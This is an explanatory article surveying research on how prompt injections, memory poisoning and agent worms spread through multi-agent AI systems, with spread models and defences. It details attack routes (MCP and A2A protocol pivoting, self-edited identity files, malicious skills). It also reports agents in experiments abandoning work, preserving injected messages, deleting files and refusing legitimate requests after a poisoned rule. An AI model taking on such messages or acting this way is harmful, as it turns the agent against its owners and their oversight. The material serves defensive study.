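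The researchers' own defence removes anything the user's task doesn't require from each agent's output and leaves the rest word for word. In AutoGen, this cut hijacking from 93% to 8% and exfiltration from 54% to almost nothing. Results against disruption were inconsistent: the attack's success rate fell from 80% to 7% in MetaGPT and from 96% to 83% in AutoGen, but rose from 60% to 74% in AgentVerse. The defence probably removes a demand for an access key because it is plainly irrelevant to a programming problem, but keeps a false statement about the problem because it looks relevant. The stranger's download address would be hard to filter out for the same reason. When the researchers adapted the attacks to this defence, hijacking in AutoGen rose from 7% to 37%.

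### Demonstrations on real products

Researchers have shown similar weaknesses in software that organisations already use. In November 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni described an attack on ServiceNow, a platform that large organisations use to handle internal requests such as IT support tickets. A user with few privileges put instructions into the text of a ticket. When a more privileged employee later asked an agent to work on the ticket, the agent read the instructions and enlisted a more powerful agent, which could read and change records that the ticket's author was not allowed to access. The agents acted with the permissions of the employee who had started the session, who might not have known that a second agent was involved.

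Costello stressed that the attack depended on default settings, not a bug in the model. Those settings put ServiceNow's agents on the same team and let them discover one another, so an agent with a harmless job could call on one with a dangerous job. ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended, and clarified its documentation. Costello advised customers to put agents with different duties in separate teams and have a person supervise the powerful ones.

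More recent cases became public in October 2026. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* ("AI agents can pass malicious commands to each other through MCP"), reported on attacks that Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security specialist, demonstrated on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, the software companies Weaviate and Rapid7, a French government digital service and the US federal government. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for AI applications to connect to tools and exchange data. In Mohiuddin's attacks, one agent picks up a malicious instruction and passes it to the next as an ordinary task. The second agent carries it out because it trusts other internal agents, although it might have rejected the same command from an outsider. In some cases the attacker could make a server send requests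 to internal services that are unreachable from outside the network.

Organisations often run MCP alongside other protocols, such as Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), through which agents delegate tasks to each other. According to *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint posted in May, the designers of each protocol assumed that it would operate alone. An attacker can therefore enter through one protocol and use the trust between them to reach something that only the other offers. Mohiuddin calls this protocol pivoting. If the hypothetical company used both, the mail agent might read its mailbox through MCP and send a task to the planning agent through A2A. A check on the A2A side would confirm that the task came from the company's mail agent, but would not show whether that agent had been manipulated. The preprint also describes the reverse, in which an attacker impersonates an agent to gain access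 to tools.

Markus Vervier, a researcher at the security company X41 D-Sec, objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. Every one of these attacks does start with a model following an instruction in material it was only supposed to process, and a model that never did so would stop them all. But prompt injection explains only how the attacker gets in, and how much they can do afterwards depends on which agents accept tasks from the misled one and what those agents have permission to do. A company can change both without making its models harder to fool.

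The severity ratings don't measure this problem very well either. Rapid7's flaw scored 2.7 out of 10, and the company fixed it in September. A flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases scored 8, but it was a conventional web vulnerability. The software followed redirects without properly checking whether they led to internal addresses. Google added lists of permitted address ranges and blocked unsafe destinations. A message may still mislead an agent into requesting a blocked address, but the toolbox will reject the request however convincing the message was.

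## How does a compromise survive after a session ends?

Clearing a conversation removes an agent's context but leaves its persistent state in place. Suppose someone at the hypothetical company spots the stranger's email before the new version goes out. Staff delete the email, close every session and restart all four agents with empty contexts. The false download address is still in the shared notes file, though, and each agent will read it as soon as it starts work.

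### Why a restart can make things worse

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that people run on their own machines and connect to messaging services. Each agent has a folder of plain text files: an identity file for its personality and values, an instruction file for its working rules, and others for skills and memories. When a session starts, OpenClaw loads these files without checking who last changed them. They go into the system prompt, the part of the context that developers train models to obey first.

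The agent can edit its own instruction files. When a stranger's message first arrives, the model has some reason to distrust it. But if the agent copies the message into an instruction file, the message returns in the next session with the authority of the owner's rules, and without the conversation that showed where it came from.

### From entry to onward passage

To outlast its session, a compromise has to enter the context, get into storage and come back into a later context. It may then pass to another agent. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which content reaches an agent's memory, and nine weaknesses in models, system prompts and system design that make those channels exploitable. A single malicious entry can influence the agent for a long time, and the attacker doesn't need access to the memory to plant it. *Hidden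 in Memory* describes an attack in which a manipulated document, web page or code repository causes an assistant to store a false memory about its user. The false memory may have no effect until several conversations later.

An agent usually looks up only the memories that seem relevant to its current task, so some false memories may be stored but go unused. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes GhostWriter, an attack that plants false memories through hidden prompts or other untrusted content. According to Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory*, the attack planted them about 98% of the time, and they later took effect about 60% of the time. An identity or instruction file needs no lookup, because the program loads it every time.

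Rates like these don't transfer easily from one product to another. *Bad Memory* (2026) found that how often attacks succeeded and how well planted text survived varied substantially between systems, models and attackers' goals. *MemoryDojo* (2026) offers a common test in which an agent works through a series of sessions that share one memory. The researchers plant false material in a single tool result and follow its effects. Some series mix office work, travel, banking and messaging to test whether something the agent read while arranging a trip affects how it later handles money.

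Ordinary use may not remove a bad rule from an agent's memory. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that write themselves new security rules after a harmful experience. One successful injection was enough to produce an over-broad rule, which made the agent refuse legitimate requests. Models that ignored the injection never wrote the rule. Harmless work afterwards could weaken the rule's effect, but the researchers never saw the agent delete it.

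The delay also makes attacks harder to test for. A 2026 study in IEEE Access, by Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague, examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, the colleague compares an attacked agent to an employee whose notebook contains a forged entry marking a certain person's requests as already approved. The employee works normally until that person asks for something.

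The study covered four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Slow drift and backdoors could look harmless for much of an interaction, so evaluations that judged each step separately missed them until their effects appeared. In *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* ("AI agents have learned to hide an attack in their own memory"), the Russian site iXBT concludes that developers should test the saved entry, the agent's replies and its later actions as one sequence. A test that ends once it finds suspicious content will miss the delayed effect. Because the researchers constructed the attacks, the study can't show how common they are in practice. iXBT also reports that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used planted text to alter an Amazon agent's summary of one session, and the text carried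 over into later sessions through that summary.

### A team of six coding agents

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest study of how stored ideas pass between agents. The researchers, from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the Swiss university EPFL, define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads any agent adopting it to pass it on. They wanted to know whether such ideas could spread through ordinary conversation, with one agent persuading the next.

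Their first experiment put six agents to work on a shared software project. Five could take tasks from a queue, edit files, run commands, message each other and write to a memory file. The sixth could only send messages, and the researchers gave it a system prompt containing an ideology and a drive to spread it. Each agent had 30 turns. Two of the ideologies were harmless (the welfare of whales and of AI systems) and two were harmful (the dominance of one country, and of AI over humans). The researchers had another model, Kimi K2.5, write successive variants of the prompt and kept those that spread best, so the results come from messages selected for spreading.

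An agent might discuss whales politely without adopting the cause, so the researchers used a strict measure of infection. At the end of each run, they warned the agents that their contexts were about to disappear and gave them one last turn to save what mattered to them. A judge model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3. Only a 3 counted as infection, and it required the agent to clearly advocate the ideology in its notes. The score measures what a later session would inherit, but it could miss an agent whose behaviour changed without it writing anything down.

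The harmless causes generally spread regardless of the model, although DeepSeek V3.2 failed to record the AI welfare cause, apparently because it lacked the ability. AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

The way the agents were connected also affected infection rates. In one version, the infected agent could message all the others. In another, it could message only one, which could then message the rest. Infection was much rarer in the second version because the idea usually failed to spread beyond the intermediate agent. However, the researchers had selected the messages in the fully connected team, so they had not selected for the ability to survive a retelling.

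Infected teams changed what they worked on. In one run, Haiku agents began writing software to translate whale calls and planned to contact marine researchers, but they had no email. In a run with Gemini agents, the AI supremacy message made them abandon their tasks and write files meant to keep the message in place. One agent also sent a request to an internal service of the cloud machine, but nothing comparable happened in the other 19 runs. With the harmful ideologies, agents commonly discussed converting or "purging" colleagues who had not joined, and some of these discussions were between agents that had both started out clean.

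### A chain of agents with wiped contexts

In the first experiment, the agents stayed in contact throughout a run, so the first agent could keep repeating itself. In the second, agents met in pairs and took ten turns each. The researchers then wiped the context of any newly infected agent and introduced it to a fresh one, following ideologies for up to ten hops. Each agent had its own isolated computer with an empty memory file and an identity file modelled on OpenClaw's, which went into the system prompt each time the agent started. An agent could carry the ideology to its next meeting only through what it had saved.

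The researchers counted an agent as infected if its files were likely to make it pass something on when it next ran. They also asked it questions to test whether it still held the original ideology. The two measures often diverged. A message about American dominance turned into one about the importance of the Linux systems the agents ran on. A campaign for AI rights lost its position on rights and became a promise to treat other minds as real. The diluted messages spread as well as the originals.

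The idea drifted because agents retold it in their own words, usually making it more acceptable, and blended it with the default identity file, which they often avoided overwriting. The messages that lasted best got agents to copy at least part of the text exactly, as Morris II did. Drift makes an infection harder to trace because the text in the tenth agent's files may look little like the text that infected the first.

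The researchers also tried messages that called for an action: leaving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency in a file, secretly altering a programming tool, deleting a user's files or running an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, at fairly steady rates over successive hops. A fifth, meant to leak secrets, never spread on Haiku and had only some success on Gemini. Some agents inspected the installation script and declined to run it.

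How well these messages spread depended heavily on where the previous agent had saved them.

| Where the sender had the message | Share of infected agents | Next agent infected | Failed because of the sender | Failed because of the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file, placed there by the researchers | First agent only | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Identity file, saved there by the agent | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
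| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the gap between 55% and 17% arose because senders that had saved the message in an ordinary file often overlooked or dismissed it on waking and never mentioned it to anyone. Excluding the meetings that failed because of the sender, the message got through about 71% of the time from an identity file and 55% from another file. The agents chose where to save the message, so some of the difference may reflect how convinced they already were. Still, the result fits how the files work, because the program loads the identity file for the agent, while the agent has to open an ordinary file and decide that it matters.

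### Which agents resisted, and what a warning did

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune to the action messages. Even the first agent, which had the message in its own identity file, removed it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, but less so when its identity file was empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Haiku 4.5, even though the researchers had developed the messages against Haiku. Neither of these two models had adopted AI supremacy in the coding team, but the requests in the action messages were phrased as useful housekeeping. A model that rejects an openly harmful ideology may still carry out a harmful task that seems routine.

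The spread of the messages also depended on each agent's circumstances. Agents with an empty identity file picked them up more easily. Agents with a coding task passed them on less often, mainly because they got absorbed in the project files and forgot to. Telling agents that they were on a social network made them more suspicious of what they received.

The most effective defense was a paragraph added to the identity file that warned of patterns of thought that try to spread themselves. It made agents almost totally immune, and it held up when the researchers tried to evolve new messages against it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to clean up its own identity file.

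The successful messages also shared an odd style, full of references to resonance, consciousness and science fiction. Most of this style can't be explained by selection for spreading, because themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 96% of the messages a model wrote from the same instructions without selection, compared with 99% of the evolved messages. Models seem to associate this language with ideas that spread. Removing it weakened the harmful messages on average, but some messages spread well without it, so searching memory files for such vocabulary would catch only some cases.

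Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses pose "a real but currently limited risk". The messages take effort to produce and may not work on another model. An attacker has little use for them if compromising one agent gives access to the shared machine, or if a flood of automated posts would reach everybody. The researchers built a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but their method failed to produce a message that could spread there through posts alone. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts but no evidence of a very successful one.

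The experiments favoured the attacker in some ways. The agents in the chain started up with little to do, were in direct contact with a talkative, unfamiliar agent, and could edit their own system prompts. Busy agents that interact briefly would probably be harder to infect. But the researchers didn't add known jailbreak techniques, and they gave the ideas only a short time to spread. They expect the risk to grow if companies use more specialised agents, since passing a message from agent to agent may be the only way for an outsider to reach the one with the right permissions, such as the hypothetical company's release agent.

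### A worm in a widely used agent program

Zhang and colleagues tested a more direct attack on an unmodified version of OpenClaw, which had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. Their worm could reach an agent through a web page, a skill from OpenClaw's public marketplace or a direct message from an infected agent. Its payload did one of three things: gather information about the machine, waste its computing power or fetch further commands from the attacker. The researchers ran all the experiments on a private network.

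The researchers ran every combination of route and payload 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. An attack succeeded only if the agent saved the planted text in its instruction file, the payload ran after a restart, and the agent then passed the text on during a routine conversation. In 63% of the trials, all three conditions were met.

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | Overall |
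|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

GLM-5 rejected most attacks through web pages and direct messages but accepted nearly every malicious skill. Skills normally come with setup instructions, so a request to change the agent's configuration looks less strange there. Repeated attempts also helped the attacker. The infected agent could try up to three times, and the average success rate was only about 46% after the first attempt.

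In 90 further trials, the researchers restarted each infected agent five times, and the planted text was still in the instruction file after the fifth restart in every trial. On average, the payload ran after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route.

In another 90 trials, the researchers let the worm travel for up to five hops. It averaged 4.8 hops through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. Skills and web pages deliver the same file each time, but the model has to rewrite the text in each direct message, and the wording drifted as it had in the chain of wiped agents. An order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a colleague, which later agents were less likely to follow.

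An adapted version of the attack also worked on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program, in 57% of 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five models. On OpenClaw, attacks through skills succeeded 91% of the time with the same model. Much of the difference is probably because Hermes scans skills for suspicious commands and loads their full text only when the agent requests it.

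Zhang and colleagues expect a real outbreak to spread more slowly than in the tests, for three reasons. The tests didn't include any Claude, GPT or Gemini model, the channels had none of the other traffic that might distract an agent, and people who saw a request to change a configuration file might step in. Their estimate of how many of the 40,000 installations an outbreak could reach depends heavily on how many other agents each installation interacts with.

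### Written rules, blocked commands and a sandbox

Zhang and colleagues next tested four of the five models with defences that OpenClaw users could already adopt, starting with written rules from the user community. General advice to be careful lowered the worm's success rate from 65% to 55%, and adding that outside content is data and not instructions lowered it to 53%. With the strictest version, which prohibited the agent from ever changing its own files at the request of a message, web page or skill, the worm still succeeded 37% of the time. According to the records, the model often read the rule and the planted text in the same file, gave them equal authority and followed whichever was more specific.

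This is much worse than the near-total immunity in *Mind Viruses*. The two studies used different models, and the warning in *Mind Viruses* described the exact kind of threat the agent would face. That warning also had to work only against persuasion in conversation, while the worm was hardest to stop when it came as a skill. Nobody has tried the *Mind Viruses* paragraph against AgentWorm, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. In both studies, however, the warning depends on the model following it.

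OpenClaw also has controls that work outside the model. One restricts or blocks the commands an agent can run, and another, the sandbox, confines all the agent's tools to a temporary copy of the system.

| Control | Text saved | Payload ran | Text passed on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

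Restricting commands gives a misleading zero in the last column. The payloads couldn't run, but agents still saved the text and passed it on almost as often as before. They could do this because OpenClaw edits files through a separate tool. A payload that didn't need the blocked commands could still do damage, and the existing payloads could too if the owner later relaxed the restriction.

The sandbox, a form of isolation, stopped the worm even if an agent followed the message and tried to edit its instruction file. The edit changed only a temporary copy, which disappeared when the session ended.

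Few people seem to use these controls. Zhang and colleagues collected OpenClaw configuration files that users had published on the code-sharing site GitHub, and could read 82 of them. None turned on the sandbox, and only three restricted commands. The 14 files from active deployments did neither. Fifty-one of the 82 required a login to reach the agent, but a login doesn't stop a worm that arrives through a conversation the agent is already allowed to have. People who publish their configuration may not be typical, and 14 deployments are a tiny fraction of 40,000. But the sandbox is off unless an owner turns it on, and Zhang and colleagues recommend making it the default.

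A sandbox that discards every change can't protect information an agent is supposed to keep. If the company's agents lost their notes each night, they would be safe from yesterday's false entry but would also forget which customers were waiting for a reply. *When Agents Remember Too Much* proposes a policy on what an agent may save and a check on each memory when the agent retrieves it. In its experiments, the combination sharply reduced GhostWriter's success while the agents remained useful.

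Cleaning up is also harder once agents have passed the compromise on. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that an owner would have to reset most of the infected agents at once, or the remaining ones could reinfect the others. At the company, if the coding agent had already saved the false address in one of its private skills, staff could delete the address from the notes file and find it there again the next day.

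## What decides how far and how fast a compromise spreads?

An infected agent may pass a compromise to nobody, to a few colleagues or to thousands of strangers. The arithmetic that epidemiologists use for diseases gives a first estimate of which is likely. Picture each agent as a point, and draw a line between two points if one agent can send text to the other. Let *k* be the number of new agents that an infected agent contacts, and *p* the chance that a contact passes the compromise on. The average number of agents that each infected agent infects is then

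R = *k* × *p*.

Each generation of infected agents tends to be larger than the one before if R is above 1, while the outbreak tends to die out if R is below 1. Equivalently, Papadopoulos and colleagues write that a mind virus tends to spread if agents interact with more than 1/*p* others.

### Two outbreaks and a chain

In their experiments, a message got through 55% of the time when the sender had saved it in its identity file and 17% of the time when the sender had saved it elsewhere. If we use these rates as *p* and assume each infected agent meets three new ones, R is 1.65 in the first case and 0.51 in the second.

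| Generation | Newly infected agents, *p* = 0.55 | Newly infected agents, *p* = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 12.2 | 0.03 |

The first outbreak has about 12 new infections in its fifth generation and is still growing. The second reaches about two agents in all, including the one that started it, because the whole right-hand column sums to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.51).

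These are averages, and chance matters a lot at the start. Even at *p* = 0.55, the first agent fails to compromise any of its three contacts 9% of the time, and about 15% of outbreaks eventually die out, though an attacker can try again.

If each agent can pass the compromise to only one other, the same 55% chance per hop gives it about a 5% chance (0.55⁵) of surviving five hops. This is consistent with the table, because three contacts per agent create 243 possible chains of five hops, and 5% of 243 is about 12. An attacker will therefore usually manage to infect some agents, but will usually fail to reach a particular agent along a particular route.

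### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses the same *p* at every hop, but messages can change as agents pass them on. AgentWorm's direct messages became less forceful as agents rewrote them, which lowers *p* over time. Some mind viruses kept spreading after they had lost their original content, so a high R would exaggerate their danger.

*k* should count every new agent that an infected agent meets before someone cleans it, so *k* rises the longer cleaning takes. Suppose an agent meets three new agents a day and infects each with a probability of 17%. If its owner cleans it after one day, *k* is 3 and R is 0.51. If the owner takes five days, *k* is 15 and R is 2.55. In a small team, a delay raises *k* less, because an infected agent soon runs out of colleagues it hasn't already met.

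Zhang and colleagues include recovery in their projection for OpenClaw. In each round, an infected agent contacts *k* others, and there is a chance *c* that its owner resets it, after which it can catch the worm again. The outbreak then settles at a level where new infections balance resets. The infected share of all agents at that point is

1 − ln(1 ÷ (1 − *c*)) ÷ ln(1 + *kp*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the result is zero or negative, the outbreak dies out. With three contacts per round, the formula gives these shares:

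| Infected agents reset in each round | Share infected, *p* = 0.55 | Share infected, *p* = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 74% |
| 25% | 70% | 30% |
| 50% | 29% | None |

When owners reset few agents, even a message that usually fails can infect most of the network. This projection assumes that a reset agent is as vulnerable as before, which is pessimistic, since an owner who finds a worm would probably also change a setting or install a check. It also assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts, which is optimistic if some have far more than others.

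An early simulation shows how fast a compromise can spread when almost nothing slows it. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents running on LLaVA-1.5, an early model that can interpret pictures. In every round, the agents formed random pairs, and one agent in each pair showed the other a picture from its album and asked a question about it. The researchers put a specially altered picture in one agent's album. After 27 to 31 rounds, almost all the agents had the picture and were producing harmful questions and answers.

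The number of rounds an infection needs to spread grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If every contact succeeds and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. In the simulation, an agent recovered when newer pictures pushed the altered one out of its album. Gu and colleagues proved that an outbreak must die out if the chance of infection per contact is no more than twice the chance of recovery per round. The factor of two arises because an agent shows its picture in only half of its chats. This is the same threshold as R = 1, with *k* counted over the whole time an agent stays infected.

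The agents in *Agent Smith* only chatted, and each passed on an exact copy of the picture. They also all ran on the same model, whereas real agents may run on different ones. Some models resist completely, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with the action messages in *Mind Viruses*. Immune agents also protect others because they don't pass the compromise on. In the outbreak with an R of 1.65, making a random 39% of agents immune would bring R down to 1.

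### Hubs, chains and hierarchies

R can be misleading when a few agents have most of the contacts. Suppose an orchestrator has 100 workers that talk only to it. The agents have about two contacts each on average, so at *p* = 0.17 the formula gives an R of 0.34, and an outbreak should fade quickly. But an infected worker has a 17% chance of infecting the orchestrator, which would then infect about 17 of the other 99 workers. Each infected worker therefore leads to almost three more on average, even though most compromises stop at the first worker.

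Large networks can contain many such hubs. In a *scale-free* network, most agents have few links and a small number have a great many. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of trading systems built on language models, notes that the threshold for an outbreak falls towards zero in these networks. Even a very small *p* may then be enough to cause an outbreak.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested how much the spread of a compromise depends on where it starts. They altered the instructions of one agent in a small team to include a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They then counted the agents that repeated the claim or relied on it. Two of the frameworks they tested, LangGraph and CrewAI, have a central agent that assigns the work.

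| Framework | Share infected, starting from the central agent | Share infected, starting from a worker |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

A false claim from the central agent reached all the workers, while a worker's false claim could reach the others only if the central agent repeated it, which it usually didn't.

Xie and colleagues also planted the notice at the start of the workflow in six frameworks. By the end, every agent was infected in five of them and 89% were in the other, even though the teams included reviewers. The team's structure mainly affected how fast the error spread. It advanced one agent at a time in a chain, while almost every agent in a team that shared a single conversation had adopted it within three messages. Speed matters because agents build on what they have already accepted. When the researchers intervened at the second message,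 the team had produced one round of contaminated work on average, compared with 3.9 rounds when they intervened at the sixth.

Their mathematical model replaces *k* with a measure of the whole network. An error should grow at first if

β × ρ > δ,

where β is the chance of passage along one link in one round, δ is the chance that an agent drops the error in a round, and ρ (the spectral radius) describes how far the links let the error circulate and reinforce itself. With five agents, ρ is 4 if everyone hears everyone else and 2 if four workers exchange messages with a central agent.

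For a one-way chain, however, ρ is 0, so the condition predicts that an error will never grow. But the researchers passed a meaningless codeword down a chain of five agents, and it reached 92% of them. An error in a chain can't circulate or multiply, but it can still reach the end if each agent is likely to pass it on. Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a heuristic, and it is least useful for chains like the one from the hypothetical company's mail agent to its release agent.

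Two teams of the same shape can also behave differently. In another test, Xie and colleagues put a false claim in an ordinary message and presented it as a company requirement. The attack succeeded every time in LangGraph but only 32% to 52% of the time in CrewAI, although both have a central agent. They attribute the gap to how each framework routes and reuses messages.

Larger organisations may arrange their agents in a hierarchy, with a lead agent for each team and an orchestrator above the leads. A claim that starts with a worker in one team needs four hops to reach a worker in another. If each hop succeeds with probability *p* = 0.55, the claim gets there by that route about 9% of the time. A claim that starts with the orchestrator needs only two hops and gets there about 30% of the time. The real difference is probably larger, because agents follow instructions from above more readily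 than suggestions from below. A hierarchy therefore gives some protection against an attacker who gets in through a worker, but little against one who can influence the orchestrator.

The shared notes file is the company's most important hub, though it wouldn't appear in a diagram of the hierarchy. The mail agent is at the edge of the team, but it can write to this file, which all the other agents read. A supervising agent could refuse to pass on what the mail agent writes, but the file has no such filter.

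*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) estimated R directly for false claims in a group of six agents that answered 1,317 quiz questions over five rounds. R was 1.08 without any defence and 0.81 with a combination of fact-checking, trust scores and isolation of unreliable agents. In a scale-free arrangement without the defence, it was 1.21. These figures are hard to apply to large networks because a claim can spread no further once all six agents have it, and six agents are too few to form a realistic scale-free network.

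### Agents with answers of their own

Counting agents as either infected or clean suits a worm better than it suits a disagreement. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied groups of agents that discuss a question to which each already has an answer. They borrowed a model of human opinion that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. After each round of discussion, an agent's new belief is

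*s* × original belief + (1 − *s*) × [*a* × current belief + (1 − *a*) × neighbours' average belief].

Here *s* is the agent's stubbornness about its original belief, and *a* is its reluctance to change its current one. The average gives more weight to neighbours the agent trusts more.

Suppose the agents have no attachment to their original beliefs (*s* is zero), except for one attacker that never changes its belief. All the other agents eventually adopt the attacker's belief, whatever the shape of the network, as long as links connect them. The attacker doesn't need to be especially competent or trusted. If the other agents keep some attachment to their original beliefs, the result is a compromise that depends partly on the attacker's position in the network.

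For example, suppose six agents trust all their neighbours equally and give equal weight to their own first answer and to what they hear. According to the model, an attacker at the centre of a star network determines 58% of the group's final average belief. The figure is 31% if all the agents talk to each other, and 23% if the attacker is at the edge of a star. As the group grows, the last two figures fall towards zero, but an attacker at the centre still determines about half.

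Abedini and colleagues then ran real discussions with six models, using questions about common sense and about which software tool to choose. One agent had instructions to defend a wrong answer for ten rounds. The researchers measured how many of the other agents abandoned a correct answer, using only questions that the group got right without an attacker. In groups of six, 65% did so when the attacker was at the centre, 33% when everyone talked to everyone, and 24% when the attacker was at the edge. Part of the reason is that workers in a star hear only from the centre, so an attacker there also prevents them from hearing each other's correct answers.

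The equation accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs, depending on the model and the questions. When the researchers fitted it to the earlier rounds and used it to predict the last three, it accounted for 77% to 97%. Those last rounds are fairly easy to predict, because beliefs usually settle before the tenth round.

Letting all the agents talk to each other looks much safer here than in *From Spark to Fire*, where a shared conversation spread the error almost at once. The tasks probably explain the difference. In the discussions, each agent had its own answer, usually a correct one, and could repeat it to the others. In *From Spark to Fire*, no agent had independent knowledge of where the data source was. The company's agents would likewise have no independent knowledge of the stranger's download address, so adding more agents to the team would add few that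 dispute it.

When agents had their own answers, larger groups generally resisted better, though size helped less when the attacker was at the centre. More stubborn agents also resisted better, but they are slower to accept a correct argument. The researchers' preferred defence was to test each agent on questions with known answers and tell the others how much to trust it. With GPT-5 mini, this reduced the attack's success rate from 19% to 2%.

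The defence failed badly when the attacker knew about the test and answered its questions correctly. The attack's success rate rose to 83%, far higher than with no defence, because the other agents now had instructions to favour the attacker's view. Rechecking agents at random reduced the rate to 35%. The same recheck worked better for Qwen3-235B, reducing the rate to 8%, below the 22% seen with no defence.

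### The same model in many places

The calculations with R treat each contact as independent, but agents often run on the same model. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of working on a system. If ten systems fail independently, the chance that it works on all ten is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all ten run the same model and receive the same input, the chance could be close to 10%, because an attack that works on one will probably work on the rest. Models involve some randomness, and systems have different instructions, so the true figure will usually lie between these two. Multiplying the probabilities would therefore usually understate the risk.

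An average *p* of 17% might mean that every message has a 17% chance of compromising each agent, or that 17 messages in 100 compromise every agent and the rest compromise none. The difference affects how outbreaks spread. In the second case, if each agent has three contacts, most messages don't spread at all, but the 17 that work spread with an R of 3. An attacker who can test messages on a copy of the model will send one of those 17.

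In at least some fields, it is common for systems to rely on the same family of models. Of the 15 academic trading schemes covered in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, 12 use models from the GPT-4 family. According to the review, markets can also spread harm without any other agent being compromised. If a manipulated agent sells heavily, the price falls, and other agents may respond by selling too. Those other agents are working as intended, so a search for compromised agents would find nothing wrong with them.

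Researchers call widespread reliance on the same model, or on very similar ones, *monoculture*. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with the first formal account, in 2021. They showed that each organisation may do best by adopting the same scoring rule, while society does worse because the organisations all make the same mistakes.

The loss can be large when several agents run on the same model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often ten such agents made the same forecasting errors. The correlation was about 0.68, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters,

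10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4.

Ten agents together did no better than one. They answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for a single agent, and the difference is within the margin of error.

Using models from different companies may limit the spread of a compromise less than expected. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests that overlapping training data and similar training methods and designs may all contribute.

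Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, covering more than 350 models, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even if different companies had made them. Replacing one leading model with another may therefore add less variety than replacing it with a weaker one.

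Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each using a model to choose the best quarter of applicants for interview. If the employers had chosen independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by all 20. When each employer used a randomly selected model, about 20% were. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, and good judges would also have rejected them, so not all of the 20% is shared error.

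*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a broader version of this objection. Two models may both fail on hard questions and succeed on easy ones without having anything else in common, so the measured amount of monoculture depends on how much agreement one expects by default. In forecasting, for example, an event that surprises everyone gives every honest forecaster a similar error. Such shared surprises probably explain part of the high correlations in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*.

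None of these studies tested attacks, and models can make the same mistake on a quiz question without sharing a weakness to planted text. More direct evidence comes from the public competition described earlier, where a second model would have resisted between 19% and 56% of the attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. A second model therefore helps, but far less than it would if the models failed independently.

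Mixing models helps most when the added model resists attacks that work on the others. If half the agents in the outbreak with an R of 1.65 ran on a model that was immune to the message, R would fall to about 0.83, and the outbreak would tend to die out. If the second model were just as vulnerable, R would stay at 1.65. A company therefore has to test the models against the same attacks to tell whether mixing them will help.

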